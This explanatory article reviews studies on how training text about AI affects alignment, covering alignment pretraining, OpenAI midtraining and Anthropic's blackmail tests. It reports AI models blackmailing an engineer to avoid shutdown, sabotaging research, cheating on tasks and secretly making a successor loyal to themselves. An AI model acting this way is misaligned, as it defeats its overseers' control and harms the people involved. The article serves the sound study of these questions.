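Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) describe *Alignment Pretraining* as the first controlled study of the hypothesis. They trained small language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from about 550 billion words or pieces of words.

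One model learned from ordinary web text, and a second learned from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two others learned from the ordinary text plus computer-written documents about AI, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set of documents, the AI chooses a misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers, and in the other it chooses an aligned one. Both sets explain why the AI rejected the alternative. Some documents are science fiction or film summaries, and others resemble research papers, news articles or lectures.

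The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, inspired by a passage in *AI 2027*, the model is designing its own successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. The added documents covered scenarios like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook on AI safety, and the researchers used them to test whether the effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

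This table shows how often the models chose the misaligned answer. "Late" means the researchers added the documents only in roughly the last tenth of pretraining.

| Text used in training | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | Matching questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
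| Misaligned examples added late | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Aligned examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The aligned examples had by far the largest effect. They worked equally well on the held-out questions, so the model hadn't just memorised the right answers. The misaligned examples had a much smaller effect when the researchers added them throughout training, and none on the held-out questions.

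After post-training, one result goes against the hypothesis. The model trained on misaligned examples throughout chose the misaligned answer 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on a lot of bad behaviour early may make it easier for post-training to suppress it. That could be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Adding the same kind of examples late left the model worse than the ordinary one after post-training, so the timing seems to matter.

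The 45% for ordinary text and the 51% are both close to the 50% that random guessing would give on questions with two options. Tice and colleagues also asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest preference for one position. Some of the gap between it and the filtered model may therefore reflect less consistent answers rather than a greater inclination to misbehave. The 67% and the 9% are harder to explain this way because both are far from 50%.

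Telling a model that it was an AI made a difference in one case. After post-training, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned answer 35% of the time without any description of its role and 41% of the time when researchers told it, "You are an AI assistant." The filtered model's rate stayed at about 31%. We would expect this if ordinary text teaches models to associate AI with bad behaviour, but the model trained on misaligned examples throughout didn't get worse either, even though it should have learned that association most strongly.

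The researchers trained only one model of each kind because training is expensive, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences. The models were also too weak to carry out long tasks, and choosing a bad answer to a question is different from doing something bad.

### The filter removed far more than fiction

The filter removed almost everything about AI, so the fall from 45% to 31% can't show that science fiction corrupts AI, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of this. One part of the filter flagged general discussion of AI, and the other flagged negative mentions of intelligent non-human beings such as HAL. Together they flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text. The filtered model was therefore trained on hardly any research papers, news stories or safety essays about AI, as well as fewer portrayals of evil robots. Removing either kind of text could have caused the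 difference, and so could removing both.

Researchers could isolate the effect of fiction by removing only stories about hostile machines from one model's training data and the same amount of unrelated fiction from another's. If the two models behaved alike, stories about hostile machines would have little influence of their own.

Tice and colleagues tested friendly fiction separately. They made one set of training stories by adding kind AI characters to old novels, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. Another set of nearly 29,000 stories featured a virtuous being with an invented label. Neither set worked nearly as well as the documents written to match the test. The second set seemed to help when they told the model it was the being with that label, which suggests that the model had learned something about the character but didn't apply it to an ordinary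 AI assistant.

The researchers offer two explanations. Most of a story is about scenery, plot and other characters, so it contains less about how an AI behaves than an article of the same length. And a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be too small to learn from a story about a friendly robot on a raft how it should behave when someone is about to shut it down. If they're right, frightening films would have less influence too, since a plot summary of *The Terminator* contains much more about missiles than about what an assistant should say. But frightening stories are already in the training text, and there are many more of them than the researchers could write for one experiment.

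### OpenAI's larger test

In March 2026 OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same idea on a more capable model, similar in size to the company's reasoning model o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, the researchers trained one copy of the model on about 230,000 of the aligned documents, another on about 230,000 of the misaligned ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and programming, but left out safety training because it could have hidden any effect of the documents.

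On the multiple-choice questions, the three copies ranked in the order the hypothesis predicts, although the differences were smaller than before. On more realistic tests, the pattern mostly disappeared. In conversations, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents usually did about equally well. When the models had to carry out tasks, such as programming problems they could only pass by cheating, all three had similar results on average.

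A blackmail test was a partial exception. The copy trained on aligned documents behaved better than the one trained on misaligned documents, as the hypothesis predicts, but both behaved substantially better than the copy trained on neither. If models simply copied the bad behavior they read about, the misaligned documents should have made the model behave worse. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the topic of AI safety more prominent in the model, regardless of what the AI in them did.

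OpenAI describes the results as early, and they don't refute the hypothesis. The researchers used only one kind of document, added it late, and may not have used enough of it. But the experiment limits what we can conclude from the fall to 9% in the smaller models, because changing how a model answers questions that resemble its training documents is much easier than changing how it behaves elsewhere. Tice and colleagues also found that their aligned documents didn't protect models from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more broadly.

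### Anthropic's blackmail test

Anthropic had its own reason to study the question. In 2025 its researchers put models from several companies into invented situations where they could achieve a goal by doing something clearly wrong. In one, the model's goal is to serve American interests, and its job includes reading a company's emails. The emails show that a man called Kyle is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. Some models, including some from Anthropic's Claude 4 family, threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

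In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider three explanations for Claude's behaviour in the blackmail test. Anthropic might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, or Claude might have picked it up from training on other skills. The researchers favour the third, that Claude's safety training hadn't prepared it for the test, so it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, while the test required Claude to act on its own using software tools. They suggest that Claude continued the prompt as if it were the opening of a dramatic story about an AI.

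In a different test, Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved considerably less when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another, randomly chosen name, though the rate was still quite high with the name Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had attached good behaviour to one named character, but it doesn't show where the bad behaviour came from.

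The researchers then tried to change how the model predicted AIs would behave by training it on new documents. They generated fictional stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave. Training on these stories made the model misbehave less, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a larger experiment, combining positive stories with documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of training on the constitution lasted through a later round of trial-and-error training (reinforcement learning).

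In some experiments, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories showed the AI setting healthy boundaries or dealing calmly with criticism in difficult everyday conversations. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether those details mattered, and think any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked.

Differences in the models and the stories may explain why this result seems to conflict with the failed *Huckleberry Finn* experiment. Claude is far more capable than a 6.9-billion-parameter model, so it may be better at applying a story's lesson to an unfamiliar situation. Anthropic's stories also described the reasons behind the AI's decisions in some detail, while the companion in a rewritten novel wasn't always the main character.

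The best results came from something other than stories. The researchers trained Claude on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. They measured the effect as an average over three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Approximate amount of text | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
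| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

A token is a word or a piece of a word. These figures aren't directly comparable with the fall from 65% to 19%, which was for blackmail alone. The advice is still impressive because it was so unlike the test, since the user had the dilemma and Claude had nothing to gain. When the researchers didn't have Claude rewrite its advice to fit the constitution better, the rate rose to 19%, so careful answers seem to have mattered more than the presence of a dilemma.

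Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in these tests, but acknowledges that other situations might still lead the model to cause harm.

### What Anthropic tested and what it claimed

When Anthropic announced this research on social media, it said it believed the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *Teaching Claude Why* says more cautiously that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction.

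Anthropic's researchers did not directly test the claim that negative stories about AI caused the blackmail. They added positive stories to the training of a model that had already learned from the negative ones, and found that this reduced blackmail. They did not retrain the model without the negative stories. Because positive stories could reduce blackmail whatever its cause, the result does not show that negative stories caused it.

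*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* makes a similar criticism. A hyperstition is an idea that helps make itself true as it spreads. The post points out that advice about dilemmas worked better than positive stories, and that this has little to do with hyperstition. In the comments, its author gives two other explanations that fit Anthropic's results.

The blackmail test itself reads like a story. According to a rule attributed to the playwright Anton Chekhov, a writer who hangs a gun on the wall in the first act should have someone fire it later. Kyle's affair is that kind of gun, because its only purpose in the emails is to make blackmail possible. A model that has learned from many stories about people blackmailing each other could play the part of an employee facing dismissal without ever having encountered HAL.

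The other is that reinforcement learning gave the model a weak drive to gain power, and the positive stories overwhelmed it. Anthropic's experiments provide some evidence against this. The comparison model in the first story experiment had been through pretraining and a little training on chat transcripts, but no reinforcement learning of its own, and it still misbehaved often enough for the stories to make a clear difference. The evidence isn't conclusive, because in at least some related experiments the transcripts came from Anthropic's reinforcement learning and might have passed on some of its effects.

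A commenter defending Anthropic replied that extra post-training might work better than positive stories even if pretraining caused the problem. The same commenter argued that the story experiments are useful evidence because they show that what a model learns in pretraining can still affect it after post-training. This is a good reply to the complaint about the advice data, but it supports the claim that the blackmail came from pretraining, which the critic mostly accepts, and not the narrower claim that it came from portrayals of evil AI. The commenter also thought the test's contrived plot probably explained much of the blackmail.

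All these explanations predict that positive stories would help, so the result does little to show which is right. An experiment that could separate them would train three models, removing stories of hostile AI from the first model's training data, stories of human blackmail from the second's, and an equal amount of unrelated text from the third's. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training each of their models at about $35,000, but models of that size can't do the blackmail test, so this experiment would need larger models and cost much more.

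Many people on social media took Anthropic's announcement to mean that people who write about dangerous AI are to blame for it, though Anthropic hadn't said so. The critic worries that this idea pressures people to keep quiet, and argues that if frightening stories did make a model dangerous, the company that trained the model on them would be responsible. That seems right, since developers, not novelists, can choose what goes into a training dataset.

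One of the *Alignment Pretraining* researchers commented that removing discussion of AI from training data helped only modestly, and that adding positive examples helped far more. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, the team said it didn't expect to recommend filtering, partly because models that knew little about misaligned AI would be worse at helping people with safety research.

### Stories about people can change an AI too

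Models might also learn bad behaviour from stories that contain no AI. The paper *Story Imprinting* (September 2026) tested this by training the existing models GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6 on thousands of short stories about people.

In the main experiment's stories, one character helps another with an everyday problem. In 100 of the 6,000 stories, the second character becomes insulting, and the helper responds with advice that sounds friendly but is subtly harmful. After training on the full set, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. When it was trained only on stories without the harmful advice, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. In one conversation about a circuit breaker that kept tripping, a trained model gave sensible safety advice, then recommended bypassing the breaker once the user insulted it.

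The models also picked up preferences that no character stated. In one set of stories, the helpers' body language suggested that they enjoyed working on spreadsheets and disliked giving emotional support, while in another set it suggested the opposite. The helpers gave good advice in both sets. When the researchers asked Kimi-K2.6 to choose between the two kinds of task, it chose spreadsheets 66% of the time after the first set and 16% after the second, compared with 43% after neutral stories.

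Some characters influenced the models more than others. The researchers wrote stories in which helpful characters started talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. After training on both, the assistant brought up bees about 50% of the time in that situation and crows about 10%. It mostly picked up the habit of the helpful characters, who resembled it. In early tests, stories about AI characters didn't influence the assistant significantly more than stories about humans did.

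These results make the critic's explanation more plausible, because they show that stories only about humans can teach an AI assistant to harm people. *Story Imprinting* also cites a 2023 study by Roger Grosse and colleagues, who estimated which training documents had most influenced a model's statement that it didn't want to be shut down. One of the most influential was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

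None of this shows that human stories caused Claude's blackmail. The researchers trained finished models on a concentrated set of artificial stories, but such stories are only a small part of real training text. The influence was much weaker in one experiment that imitated an ordinary mixture of pretraining text.

If characters who resemble the assistant do have more influence in ordinary training, counting evil robots would be a poor way to estimate the risk. A model might learn more from HAL, which is polite, knowledgeable and helpful until it starts killing people, than from Skynet, which barely speaks in the first Terminator film. It might also learn more from a courteous human adviser who betrays a client. But that would mean applying the result from the bees and crows to far more complicated stories than the ones in the experiment.

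The results also complicate the persona selection model, in which training changes a language model's behaviour by giving it evidence about which character it should play. A story about two people isn't direct evidence about the language model's own character, and an interest in bees isn't part of any familiar persona. The researchers suggest that the language model instead matches patterns between situations, so if helpful characters in stories respond to insults in a certain way, it does the same when a user insults a helpful assistant.

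### Human values without a necessary link

A model that picked up fairly human values from human writing wouldn't refute the orthogonality thesis. Its values would come from what people wrote and what developers chose to train it on, not from its intelligence, and different text could have produced an equally capable model with worse values.

The small models that Tice and colleagues trained are a modest example. After post-training, the four main versions had average scores between 45% and 49% on seven tests of general ability. The share of misaligned answers varied much more, from 13% to 35%. These models were far from superintelligent, and choosing between two written answers is very different from having a final goal. Still, changing the text about AI in their training data changed their choices much more than their abilities.

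*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* argues that stories will matter little for an AI much more intelligent than us. Such an AI could work out that power is useful for almost any goal, just as a good programmer can see how to cheat on a test without reading about cheating. A commenter replied that this argument is about how an AI would pursue its goals, not which goals it would have. If orthogonality is true, intelligence doesn't determine an AI's goals, so people have good reason to influence them by whatever method works, including training the AI on stories.

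An AI with a goal would still have reasons to avoid shutdown even if its developers deleted every copy of *2001* from its training text. But the training text might affect which goal it has and whether it cares about the people in its way.

It isn't clear whether the influence of such text will grow or shrink as models improve. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports a concern from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, that the problem could become far worse once models start to classify themselves as superhuman AIs, because people have written much more negatively about superhuman AI than about chatbots. This is still a prediction, and OpenAI's experiment on a more capable model found a weaker effect than the one seen in the small models.
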